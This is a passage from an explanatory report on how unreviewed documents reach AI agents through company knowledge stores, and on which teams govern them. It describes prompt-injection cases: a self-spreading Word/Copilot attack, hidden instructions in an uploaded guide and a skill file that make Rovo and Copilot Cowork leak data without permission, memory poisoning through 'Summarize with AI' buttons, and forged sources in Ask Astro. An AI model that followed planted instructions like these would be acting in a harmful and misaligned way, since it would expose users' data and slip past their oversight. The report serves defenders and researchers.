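Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the malicious programs that spread by copying themselves. Researchers had earlier built one, Morris II, for AI email assistants. The Word attack is less independent than the name suggests, because its instructions spread only when somebody uses an infected document as a source for another Copilot draft. The number of infected documents will grow if each leads to more than one other on average, and the spread will eventually stop if each leads to fewer than one. A two-step test can't show which would happen in a real company. Quarterly reports are a favourable case for the attacker, because people routinely start a new one from the last.

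### How outside text comes to look like internal work

The copying also hides the text's outside origin, which is the clearest warning sign. The table traces the instructions through the three documents, using Måløy's example to show who created each one.

| Document | Who created it | Where it came from | Where its hidden instructions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | An outside firm | A public website | The attacker |
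| First-quarter report | An employee, with Copilot | The company's own files | The market analysis |
| Second-quarter report | A colleague, with Copilot | The company's own files | The first-quarter report |

A cautious employee might hesitate over the market analysis, and a company could prohibit using downloaded files with Copilot. That rule would not cover the first-quarter report, because an employee created it on the company's system for a legitimate purpose. The ordinary record of its origin would therefore be correct.

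This record describes the file, but the instructions moved from one file to another. By the time a colleague drafts the second-quarter report, the market analysis is no longer among the sources. An investigator who found the false figures would have to work backwards through the reports and find out what Copilot had read when it wrote each one. Måløy argues that this makes the manipulation harder to trace, which seems sound. Keeping a list of sources with every AI-written draft would help the investigation, but it would not stop the next draft from going wrong.

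The same thing could happen in a wiki. If the furniture retailer's content team asked an assistant to draft help articles from old tickets, instructions that a customer had hidden in a complaint could end up in an article under an employee's name. The agent would then retrieve them from the wiki, the part of the document store that the retailer has most reason to trust.

### Two fixes for the Word attack

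Microsoft tried to fix the Word attack twice before Måløy published. He first reported it on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 31 March. On 3 April Microsoft introduced a new editing mode, which blocked the original wording of the attack. Måløy verified the block on 9 April and, the same day, got the attack to work in the new mode with a different task. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the whole attack chain on the even newer GPT-5.6.

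The attack still worked on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. Måløy had planned to wait 90 days and extended the period twice. He described the general method because he reasoned that companies can't reduce a risk they don't know about, but he withheld the exact text. He advised companies to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before using them with Copilot, and check Copilot's drafts before sharing or reusing them. He said none of these steps fully solves the problem.

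Måløy also gives a reason to expect further failures. A model has to read a document to decide whether it is malicious, and reading it can influence the decision. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." This is a good argument against relying on a model as the only inspector, but it applies less to ordinary software. A program that removed white text before the model saw it would not follow instructions in the document, though it would miss instructions written in visible text.

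### Files that users bring in themselves

In two further cases, the employee gives the malicious file directly to the agent. PromptArmor reported both. It sells monitoring of the AI products that businesses buy, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but it published enough detail about each attack for the vendor and customers to check its claims.

The first demonstration concerns Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira (a tracker for tasks and support tickets) and Confluence (a wiki). In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, an employee finds an online guide to organising a backlog of work, uploads it to Rovo, and asks for help with some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide cause Rovo to search the tickets and the wiki, then open a web address on the attacker's site with their contents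 attached. The attacker reads the data in the site's log, which records the address.

Rovo did not ask for permission. When the employee reopened the conversation, it contained only the suggested ticket changes. The attack also worked when the company had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening a page. An administrator who had turned search off could reasonably have believed that Rovo could not reach outside websites.

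PromptArmor adds that the instructions could come from any source, including support tickets from outside the company. If that is right, a customer could attack the furniture retailer by writing a complaint. This is plausible because an uploaded file and a retrieved ticket end up in the same prompt. But the demonstration used an uploaded file, which the agent is certain to read. It would read a ticket only if the ticket ranked high enough in a search.

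PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian opened a case and thanked PromptArmor, but more than two months later it had sent nothing else. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

The second case is Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. Users can give it "skills", files that explain how to do a particular job. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, describes an attack in which the user uploads a skill found online and asks for a summary of the week's work. Five of the skill's 81 lines are malicious. They instruct Cowork to collect links that let anyone download the user's recent files without logging in, and Cowork puts those links in a Teams message to the user. Opening the message sends the links to the attacker's site.

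According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but it did not ask when the recipient was the user. This exception is dangerous because displaying the message can trigger a request to an outside website, though it is understandable, since messages to oneself seem harmless and approving each one would be tiresome.

A skill, like the procedures in a company's wiki, is there for the agent to follow, so OpenAI's rule that files have no authority by default is of limited help. The agent would have to accept 76 lines and recognise that the other five, which were about as long as the rest, were instructions to do something the user would not want.

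The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in twenty tries. The trials began with an automatic setting that chose between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more advanced Claude Opus 4.7. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same skill worked and the agent gave away more files, because it searched for recent documents more thoroughly.

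Cowork can also run a task on a schedule. A user might well schedule a weekly summary, which would repeat the leak every week with nobody watching.

PromptArmor attributes all this to how Microsoft designed the product, and describes no fix. It suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, but this would also stop employees from printing files or opening them in the desktop version of Word. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw, in which code bundled with a skill could contact an attacker's server. According to PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, the company reported this flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft had fixed it by 19 August.

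Microsoft's record across these cases suggests that vendors find flaws in a single component much easier to fix than flaws that arise from a product's main function. When data leaked through a particular component, such as the environment that runs Python code, Microsoft closed the gap within about four months. It had no comparable remedy for the Word attack, which depends on Copilot reading source documents and writing from them, which is what it is for. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and Atlassian doesn't fit it, since the fault in Rovo was in one identifiable tool and still went unfixed.

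### How much of this is real attack?

None of these reports describes a real theft. Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Måløy's disclosure does not mention criminals using the Word attack. Microsoft said in 2025 that nobody had exploited EchoLeak.

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries some weight because Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own records. Cato and Måløy can't see what happens in most companies' accounts, so their statements carry less. Victims might not notice an attack either, because the Rovo conversation looked normal afterwards and Cowork's activity log did not display the harmful part of the message. The lack of known cases probably means that such attacks are uncommon so far, but it doesn't prove that there have been none.

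The best evidence about real attempts comes from the public web. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. The extra steps were necessary because most of the first matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

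Much of the rest was not criminal. Some website owners had hidden jokes, such as an instruction to change the tone of an AI assistant's replies. Others asked assistants to add useful context to a summary, or to stay away from the site. One owner sent assistants to a page that never finished loading. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, in at least one case with text apparently written by an automated marketing tool.

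Google classed injections as malicious if they tried to steal data or destroy it, for instance by getting an agent to delete every file on its user's computer. It found only a small number that tried to steal data, and none of the malicious injections used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The monthly copies also vary in size, and Google does not mention adjusting for this. The rise is a reasonable sign of growing interest, but it measures pages that contain such text, not successful attacks.

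Forcepoint, another security company, also searched the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Forcepoint's study with Google's and reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. The marketing text in Google's study is consistent with that interpretation, but people copying the same published example would also produce similar text.

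The clearest real-world case of planting text in a store involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding hidden instructions to the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to recommend. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, the instruction may influence answers weeks later. In Microsoft's illustration, a finance chief asks for advice on cloud providers and gets a recommendation that was planted through a button on a blog.

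This was already happening outside the researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft says it observed numerous attempts, both on the public web and in data from its security software. An attempt succeeds only if the visitor clicks and the assistant accepts the instruction and later acts on it. Still, the method costs almost nothing, and a company that wants more customers has an obvious reason to try it. At present, the furniture retailer may be more likely to be attacked by a supplier who slips a recommendation into a care guide than by a thief.

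Google's study can't show how often anyone tries this inside a company, because it used data from Common Crawl. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, including nearly every internal wiki, ticket archive and shared drive.

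## How does unreviewed content get into the store?

Most unreviewed content gets into a company's knowledge store through ordinary work. Employees write wiki pages, customers send complaints, and software copies files from one system to another. All of this happened before companies had AI agents, under rules that suited human readers.

### Wiki pages and the case for publishing first

Many companies let any employee edit the wiki, because the person who notices a mistake can usually fix it fastest. In its *Knowledge Article Review Process*, the software company GitLab tells its support staff that they all own the knowledge base and must keep it up to date. Experts review the articles periodically, after colleagues have already used them.

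Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), a method for support desks, deliberately has staff share articles before anyone reviews them. Staff write an article while they solve a customer's problem, share it at once, and correct it the next time somebody uses it. The Consortium for Service Innovation, the nonprofit association that maintains KCS, renamed it Knowledge-Centered Success in April 2026. Its current guide, *Knowledge-Centered Success*, draws on more than thirty years of members' experience.

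Each article has a confidence label. "Not Validated" means that its author is unsure of the answer it contains, or that the article doesn't meet the writing standard. "Validated" means that a trained colleague is confident in it. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2* recommends sharing both kinds with colleagues, in case someone else is dealing with the same problem.

KCS mostly checks authors instead of individual articles. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 7.1* compares the system to driving licences.

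| Licence | What the holder may do without a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Draft articles labelled Not Validated and edit their own |
| Contributor | Mark articles as Validated and improve those that only staff can see |
| Publisher | Make articles visible to customers and edit them afterwards |

Contributors and Publishers should pass an exam, and anyone who keeps showing poor judgment should lose the licence. Coaches, who usually spend half their time on ordinary support work, review the Candidates' articles. A new programme needs about one coach for every five to eight people, while a mature programme needs about one for every fifty. Companies vary the scheme, and some give everybody a Publisher's rights from the start. According to the Consortium for Service Innovation's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?*, the current guide calls the licensing scheme the proficiency model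 to avoid confusion with software licences.

Organizations skip prior review mainly because it takes too much staff time. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 4.1* estimates that staff will rarely or never reuse up to 80% of articles, and argues that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If a support desk writes 1,000 articles and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 250 hours, and up to 200 of those hours could go to articles that staff rarely or never reuse.

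Delaying publication also does harm. The Consortium says that support knowledge begins to lose value 30 days after staff first discover a problem, while many organisations that don't use KCS take 60 to 90 days or more to release an article. It cites no study for these figures, but the argument doesn't depend on exact ones. If a lamp overheats, for example, a rough warning today is more useful than a polished one in two months.

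KCS makes an exception for policy, legal and regulatory text, which only designated people may write or change. The furniture retailer's refund policy would fall under this exception, but a support worker's article about handling broken lamps probably would not, even though the agent could rely on it when deciding the same refund.

### When the reader is an agent

This method relies on readers to use judgment before they act on an article. The Consortium tells staff to use a Not Validated article only if it fits the case and they are confident in the answer. Even Candidates should not share an article that they don't understand.

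An experienced employee who finds a doubtful article about broken lamps can see its label, remember that the retailer has changed suppliers, and ask a coworker. The retailer's agent receives only a chunk of the article. The label is in a separate database field, so the agent sees it only if engineers add it to the prompt. Even then, the agent may not know about the new supplier.

KCS also relies on people who use an article to notice problems and fix them, which the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 2.1* calls "reuse is review". An agent can use an article repeatedly without any person reading it, so this review may not happen.

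Some support desks treat an article's use as evidence of its quality. The Consortium describes a "conveyor belt" that some members have used while learning the method. Once staff have used an article three times, a five-day timer starts. When it runs out, the article becomes visible to customers unless an employee intervenes, even if no one has validated it. Similarly, experienced staff at Miami University's help desk move an article up one status each time they use it. These shortcuts are reasonable when each use involves a person solving a problem. If the software also counted an AI agent's searches as uses, three customers with the same question could start the timer in a single morning.

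Customer feedback also becomes less reliable. The Consortium expects customers to point out quickly when an article doesn't work. But a customer who talks to the agent may never see the article behind the answer, and one who gets a refund they weren't entitled to has little reason to complain.

The estimate that up to 80% of articles are rarely or never reused is based on how people work, and an agent's searches may follow a different pattern. A search can retrieve an article that nobody has opened for three years if its wording matches the question. Where articles are reviewed only when people use them, an article like this has had the least review.

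The Consortium for Service Innovation's *From Service to Success* says that companies should base AI on validated knowledge, and a company could index only articles with that label. This would help, but the label means that a colleague trusts the answer and that the article meets the writing standard. It doesn't mean that anyone checked for hidden instructions or decided whether the article may direct a refund. Older articles may also have no useful label. In ServiceNow, a widely used support-desk system, articles written before a company turned on the KCS features get a confidence value of "None", according to ServiceNow's *Managing KCS article states*.

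### Tickets and comments

Customers can add text to the ticket archive without a licence, just by sending a complaint. Support staff then add notes for one another, often before they know the answer. The Consortium reports that organisations increasingly use these notes in place of unfinished articles, and that this works well if colleagues can search them. A colleague with the same problem can benefit from a half-finished diagnosis because they know it is incomplete, but an AI agent might present the first guess as the solution.

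Customers' wording can also end up in the wiki. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *The Purpose Behind the Practices* advises staff to record a problem from the customer's perspective and "in their words", so that later searches will find it. This is good advice for the same reason that the staff note about the lamp outranked the official policy in the similarity calculation. But an employee who follows it may copy a customer's text into an article under the employee's own name.

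Unreviewed content can also enter through comments under help articles. Document360's *Prompt Injection* warns that a language model can take in comments, article feedback and community posts along with the articles. Document360 sells knowledge-base software, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but this route exists wherever the search includes comments, and people usually edit comments less carefully than articles.

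### A note for five people

Connectors can add far more text than any single author, because they copy whole drives. Suppose five people in the retailer's warehouse keep a note on a shared drive that reads, "Broken lamps: refund at once, don't ask for photos." They wrote it during a week when an entire delivery arrived smashed, and all five know it no longer applies. A year later, the platform team connects the drive to the support agent. The next customer who reports a broken lamp may get a refund because of that note.

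Nobody changed the note, so no edit triggered a review. The platform team approved a connection to a drive and probably never opened the file. But once the note was indexed, a reminder shared among five colleagues became a source for answering every customer who asks about lamps.

Microsoft says that its connector for Egnyte, a file-storage service, indexes the files in a company's Egnyte domain. With one setting, the administrator can either keep the existing permissions or choose "Everyone", which lets all the company's Microsoft 365 users search all the indexed files. The connector doesn't index comments and replies. This keeps out one kind of unreviewed text, but it also means that a file can be indexed without a colleague's comment that it is out of date. Microsoft also notes that an item with missing properties or content can remain searchable in Copilot.

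Companies that build their own search index have to manage permissions themselves. Engineers at Microsoft describe a design that copies each document's permissions into the index, so the system can check them whenever somebody asks a question.

Correct permissions would not solve the warehouse problem, because they determine who may see a text, not how far an agent should rely on it. Permissions can also be much looser than employees realise. Microsoft warns that the files Copilot draws on may include widely shared ones that its user doesn't know about. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites an estimate by the vendor Concentric AI that 16% of business-critical data in the average company's Microsoft 365 account is overshared. Besides the usual worry that the wrong person will read it, a widely shared file can influence the answers that many more people get.

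Administrators often have to take an extra step to exclude material. Microsoft offers a setting that blocks overshared SharePoint sites from Copilot and other agents, but someone has to recognise the problem and turn the setting on. Intercom's Fin, by contrast, can use an article only after someone enables that article.

Microsoft distinguishes connectors that copy data into an index from those that build no index and fetch data when a user asks. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), a framework for running retrieval systems, similarly distinguishes between an index built from a curated collection and direct access to email servers, databases or the web, where the text may be uncurated.

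### Public documents and the Ask Astro audit

Companies also import text that their employees didn't write, such as a manufacturer's care guide or posts from a public forum. An early example is Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, and related products from the company Astronomer. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the chatbot's code in 2024. The firm's *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* describes four flaws, two of which concern how text got into the store.

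The chatbot drew on official documentation and the company's blog, as well as user-submitted code, problem reports on GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and discussions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, but otherwise gave community text the same authority as the official documentation.

Trail of Bits rated one flaw as high severity. The chatbot collected new text on a schedule but had no process for removing text that later disappeared from the original site. An attacker who knew the schedule could use several fake accounts to stage a forum discussion just before a collection run, then delete it right after. Moderators would have little chance to see it, but the chatbot would keep its copy.

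The other ingestion flaw let an attacker forge a source. The software joined the title, date, author and comments of each GitHub report into one text with a fixed layout. Anyone could write a comment that imitated this layout and looked like a separate report by a different author, such as an Astronomer employee. A clean-up rule made the forgery easier by deleting everything between one standard phrase and the last appearance of another. An attacker could therefore hide the genuine discussion by repeating the second phrase at the end.

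This forgery matters to any company that plans to rank text by author. The GitHub record was correct, but the software converted it to plain text that an attacker could imitate. Trail of Bits rated the forgery as low severity, and the developers fixed the flaw.

The audit found weaknesses in code and did not report an attack. Ask Astro was a reference design, meant to teach developers how to build such systems, and Trail of Bits considered it understandable that the design lacked the moderation a business would need. But developers copy reference designs, so they can copy the omission too. Trail of Bits recommended that deletions and corrections pass automatically to the index. It also recommended that people review the index itself, because a forum's moderators don't work for the chatbot's owner and may have different priorities.

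### Text that an AI system writes

Support desks increasingly use AI to write the articles that AI will later retrieve. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Common Challenges at the Intersection of KCS and AI* lists ten practical uses, including generating articles and drafting changes from customer feedback. The Consortium's *Technique 2.3* now recommends letting "permissioned people and systems" update knowledge while they handle a request.

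The recommendation makes sense for a system that corrects a product name in forty articles. It fits less well with the licensing scheme, which requires people to show good judgment before they gain more rights. The guidance explains how a knowledge worker earns permissions, but not how software would.

Readers can also be less likely to doubt an AI-written article than a colleague's hurried note, because it is usually fluent and follows the template. If the model misread one ticket, the article may present a single exception as a general rule. If somebody planted instructions in the ticket, the model might carry them over into the article, as Copilot did with the Word reports. The agent may then retrieve the article and base answers on it, and the next AI-written article may draw on those answers.

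### Old versions and growing files

Old text stays in the store mainly because adding is easier than removing. A colleague asked to write this year's refund policy is done once it is written. Finding last year's policy, its translations and the copy in a training folder is separate work, and deleting a page can break links from old tickets. For this reason, the Consortium advises staff to archive worthless articles instead of deleting them. Archived articles are hidden from ordinary searches but can still appear in advanced ones, so the platform team has to make sure that the agent's connector excludes them. The Consortium also says that flagged articles that are already published should generally stay visible unless they pose an active risk to customers, so the agent can keep using them while the problem is unresolved.

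The best measurements of how such text accumulates come from software projects. Coding agents such as Claude Code start each session by loading a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explains how the project works and what the agent should do. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public projects. Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the tool, had changed more than once. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any.

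*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) loosely cites the same study as showing that only 14.5% of context files specify governance and security constraints. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues report 14.8% for security and 14.5% for performance, meaning how fast or efficiently the software runs. They have no category for governance. They classified 332 files by hand, so the difference between the two percentages is a single file.

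By comparison, 75.9% of the files covered testing and 70.8% covered how to write the code, so developers evidently use these files mainly to get work done. The study shows that instructions for agents accumulate and seldom mention security. Its security category covers advice about the software, such as how to avoid vulnerabilities, and doesn't record whether anyone had checked that the file itself was safe for an agent to follow. Many projects require a second person to approve any change, including changes to these files, but the study did not measure how often this happened, so it can't show what share of the instructions is unreviewed.

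### How many companies are exposed

One survey gives a rough idea of how many companies connect AI to outside text, though none has counted the unreviewed documents in company stores. IANS, a research firm that serves security teams, and the recruiting firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers in April and May and published the results in July (IANS, 2026). In 74% of cases, the company's AI environment drew data from external sources through plug-ins and similar connections. Only 29% of organisations had carried out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

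If both percentages describe the same 113 organisations, between 45% and 71% of them used external data without having done such testing. At least 45% must be in both groups because the 74% that used external data and the 71% that had not done the testing add up to 145%.

External data is broader than unreviewed content in that it would include exchange rates a plug-in fetches from a bank, but it would leave out the warehouse note, which never left the company. The testing figure is also generous, since a single test of one chatbot could presumably count. In IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), only 16% of organisations list AI-specific adversarial testing among the controls they use, and 19% have defences against prompt injection. Another 37% say adversarial testing isn't currently a priority.

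## Which team controls what, in practice and under the standards?

At a company like the furniture retailer, the content, platform and security teams each control part of the path from a document to an agent's action, and the software suppliers control the rest. Each team mostly looks for the problems it handled before the company had an agent, so editors look for mistakes and security staff look for intruders. Often no team is responsible for the decisions that matter only because an agent reads the text.

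### The usual division of work

The arrangement below is typical, judging by how suppliers and support desks describe the work, but no survey has counted which teams run which controls. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

| Control | Usual owner | What the owner checks, or would check |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship rights | Content team | Whether someone knows the subject and writes well enough to edit the wiki |
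| Editorial approval | Content team, or the department that sets the policy | Whether the page is accurate and readable |
| Retirement of old pages | Content team | Whether people still need the page |
| Connector set-up | Platform team | Whether the connection works and copies the right folders |
| Index permissions | Platform team, under the security team's rules | Whether each user can find only what they may open |
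| Scanning | Security team, often with the supplier's filter | Whether a file contains malware, passwords or typical injection phrases |
| Agent privileges | Platform team, with the security team's approval | Whether the agent has only the tools its job needs |
| Outbound connections | Security team, and the supplier for built-in features | Which outside addresses the software can contact |
| Logging | Platform team and supplier keep the logs; security team reads them | Logins, tool calls and errors |
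| Incident response | Security team | Whether someone broke in, and how to stop them |
| Product defaults and patches | Supplier | Whether the product works as documented and has known flaws |
| Approving a page for an AI system to retrieve | Often nobody | Whether the text is safe and suitable for a model to read |
| Ranking sources that conflict | Often nobody | Which text the agent should follow |
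| Deciding that a page may direct an agent's action | Often nobody | Whether this page is enough reason to pay a refund |
| Confirming that a retired page has left the index | Often nobody | Whether the agent can still find it |
| Reversing what the agent did because of a bad page | Often nobody | Which refunds or emails were wrong |

Content teams also make technical choices that affect an agent. NHIMG, a group concerned with the accounts and credentials that software uses, argues that a small change to a website's template can alter what an agent extracts from a page or how it acts on it. Agents often accept the first page that loads. If the retailer moves its refund policy and the old address now leads to a general returns page, a person would probably notice and keep looking, while the agent might answer from the general page. NHIMG offers no data on how often this happens. It recommends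 checking the text that the agent fetched, not just the page as a browser displays it. Both teams are needed for this check because the platform team has the fetched text and the content team knows what it should contain.

Logs raise a similar difficulty. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Failed tool calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. But an honest mistake doesn't produce these failures. When the agent pays a refund under last year's policy, every tool call succeeds, and the log looks normal to a security analyst who has never read the policy. An editor would recognise the old wording at once but may not have access to the log.

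Some companies have begun to assign decisions that often have no owner. Intercom's per-article switch makes someone responsible for approving each article for Fin, and the small support knowledge base with a source map has a written rule for which document takes precedence. It is less clear who should decide whether to let a page direct an action. The retailer's finance department knows who should get a refund, the editor controls the page, and the platform team gave the agent its refund tool. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others had decided the agent could issue refunds based on the page alone.

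Reversing an agent's mistakes also requires a business decision. If an agent wrongly refunds 40 customers, the security team can switch it off and the platform team can restore the database from an earlier copy. But restoring it would also erase the record of that day's legitimate refunds, and neither team has the authority to ask the 40 customers for their money back. The SiliconANGLE analysis *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that recovery may be the least mature part of managing agents, because the technology can be running again before the company can trust its records.

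### Supplier and customer

SiliconANGLE's analysts also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility means carrying out a task, accountability means answering for the result, and liability means bearing the cost, as determined by contracts and the law. A supplier can be responsible for running a filter while the retailer remains accountable for what its agent tells customers.

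Under one proposal, the supplier would be responsible for the integrity of its product, including tested defaults, clear controls and audit records that nobody can alter. The customer would be responsible for decisions about the agent's use, including what it is for, how much authority it has and who may restart it after a failure. They would share some duties, such as preserving evidence and agreeing which actions need approval. The proposal is based partly on conversations at a security vendor's conference, and existing contracts may divide the work differently.

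Under this split, the customer would be responsible for most retrieved text. That seems right, because the company that sells a support agent has no way of knowing that the retailer's return period is 30 days. But the customer can meet that responsibility only through the controls that the supplier provides. For example, only Atlassian could have fixed the web-search setting that still let Rovo open web pages. A customer that carelessly chooses permissions for Microsoft's Egnyte connector, however, is responsible for that mistake.

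The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, divides duties more formally in its AI Controls Matrix, with separate guidance for each kind of company. Its *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommend an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. That schedule may suit a product's code better than a wiki, which changes every day. A company would also have to decide for itself whether connecting a new shared drive counts as a significant change.

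The matrix's volume for buyers, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers*, treats the customer as a single party. Even if the retailer and its supplier agreed on every duty in their contract, the retailer would still have to divide its share among its own teams.

### Three surveys of ownership

Three surveys from 2026 covered who is in charge of securing or governing AI. The results show how often that responsibility is unsettled near the top of a company, but not who reviews content such as wiki pages, because none of the surveys included questions about content teams.

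Zeltser, who teaches at the security training organisation SANS Institute, and Sounil Yu published answers from more than 300 security professionals in September. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026), published in October, reports on a survey by IANS and Artico Search whose AI questions went to 514 chief information security officers (CISOs). *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) analyses 228 responses to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey of IT and security professionals.

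| Survey | What it asked about | Answers without a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Zeltser and Yu | Primary accountability for AI security decisions | One in eight shared it with no primary owner; another one in eight had not established it |
| IANS and Artico Search, in Hinton | Primary accountability for AI governance | 15% to 19% had no single accountable executive, depending on company size |
| Cloud Security Alliance, in Baron | Who decides how agents log in and what they can access | 9% had no clear owner |
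| The same survey | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended | 9% shared it across teams; 15% were unsure |

The figures differ partly because the survey questions differ. A company can know who issues its agent's passwords and still have no executive in charge of AI. *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, a survey of 650 CISOs by the security software company Splunk, reports that 96% are "responsible for AI governance and risk management". In the IANS survey, between 7% and 26% of CISOs had primary accountability for AI governance. Both results can be true because many people can be responsible for parts of a job while one person is accountable for all of it.

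#### Zeltser and Yu

This survey comes closest to the subject of retrieved documents. It covered several types of AI asset, including "runtime AI data", which means the prompts, retrieved content and memory that an agent works from. The three assets least likely to have a dedicated control (one the company set up specifically for that asset) were runtime data, agents' identities and the software that connects models to tools. Respondents most often named runtime data and agents' identities as their biggest worry.

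A company without a dedicated control may still protect the data. Respondents most often secured AI with existing general tools and processes, so a company with strict wiki permissions could truthfully report no dedicated control for retrieved content. The category also groups together customers' questions, wiki pages and saved memories, and a company might protect one of these well and the others badly.

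The sample is probably not typical either. According to GlobeNewswire's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026), the survey was anonymous and open to anyone whose job includes securing AI. In *AI Security Survey*, Zeltser also asked readers to pass it to "a peer who owns AI security". Companies with such a person were therefore more likely to take part, so the true share of companies without one may be higher than the survey found.

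Respondents whose companies had not established accountability were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these companies haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but one in eight of just over 300 people is only about 40. A company that has barely started using AI might also lack both an owner and controls for that reason alone.

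Other surveys don't settle whether ownership helps. IANS's spring survey of 113 CISOs found clearly defined ownership of AI governance at 74% of the companies whose CISOs were optimistic about managing AI risk, and at 40% of those whose CISOs were pessimistic. Optimistic CISOs don't necessarily work at safer companies, though. Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), a poll of 201 senior security leaders in the United States, found the highest rates of AI-related incidents where a CISO led the security function. Cognizant, a consultancy, attributes this to better detection, which is reasonable, since companies that don't look for incidents will report few.

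Cognizant's poll also differs from Zeltser and Yu's on what worries people. Its respondents ranked prompt injection and context poisoning (planting false or malicious text where a model will read it) among their lowest concerns, although these attacks had the highest incident rates in the sample. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security may think more about such attacks than the average security leader does.

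#### IANS and Artico Search

In the October survey of 514 CISOs, the executive most often named as having primary accountability for AI governance varied with company size. At companies with under $1 billion in revenue, it was the CISO (26%). At companies with $1 billion to $10 billion, it was the chief information officer (38%). Above $10 billion, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), followed by the chief information officer (18%). Only 73 CISOs came from the largest companies, so that four-point gap represents about three respondents.

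The share of companies without a single accountable executive barely changed with company size. Infosecurity Magazine's *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* gives the range as 14% to 19% instead of 15% to 19%, a difference too small to matter. It matters more that we don't know what these companies do instead. A committee that meets every week might govern AI well without any one executive in charge, and an accountable executive at one of the other companies may never have considered whether the support agent should read old tickets.

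In the survey, 65% of the largest companies had a head of AI security, though most of these people also held another leadership role. A platform team could use the title to find someone to ask about a new connector. The survey did not cover what these people do, so it doesn't show whether their work includes the contents of a knowledge store.

#### The Cloud Security Alliance

The January survey covered which accounts agents use and what those accounts can open. The security team was the primary owner of this access at 28% of organisations, followed by development or engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and specialist identity teams at 9%. When an agent did something unintended, 28% assigned responsibility to security or IT, 25% to development or engineering, and 18% to business or product owners. That last group is probably the closest to content teams in any of the three surveys, because the business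 owner of a support agent may also own the policies it follows.

The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, overstates one result. Baron's 68% is the share that could not tell AI agents' actions from humans' "very clearly", and some of them may manage it fairly well.

Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. This may explain why the survey covers access in detail but barely covers the text that agents read.

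### What the security guidance covers

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes free security guidance, maintains the best-known list of risks for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August for developers, architects, security teams and CISOs, but did not name content teams as readers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, data and model poisoning is fifth, and misinformation is seventh. "Vector and embedding weaknesses", the category closest to a company's knowledge store, is ninth.

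Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the scope of this ninth category has not changed since the previous edition. The entry in that edition, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, recommends permissions that apply within the index, regular audits of the knowledge base for hidden code and poisoning, a thorough review when a company combines data from different sources, and accepting data "only from trusted and verified sources".

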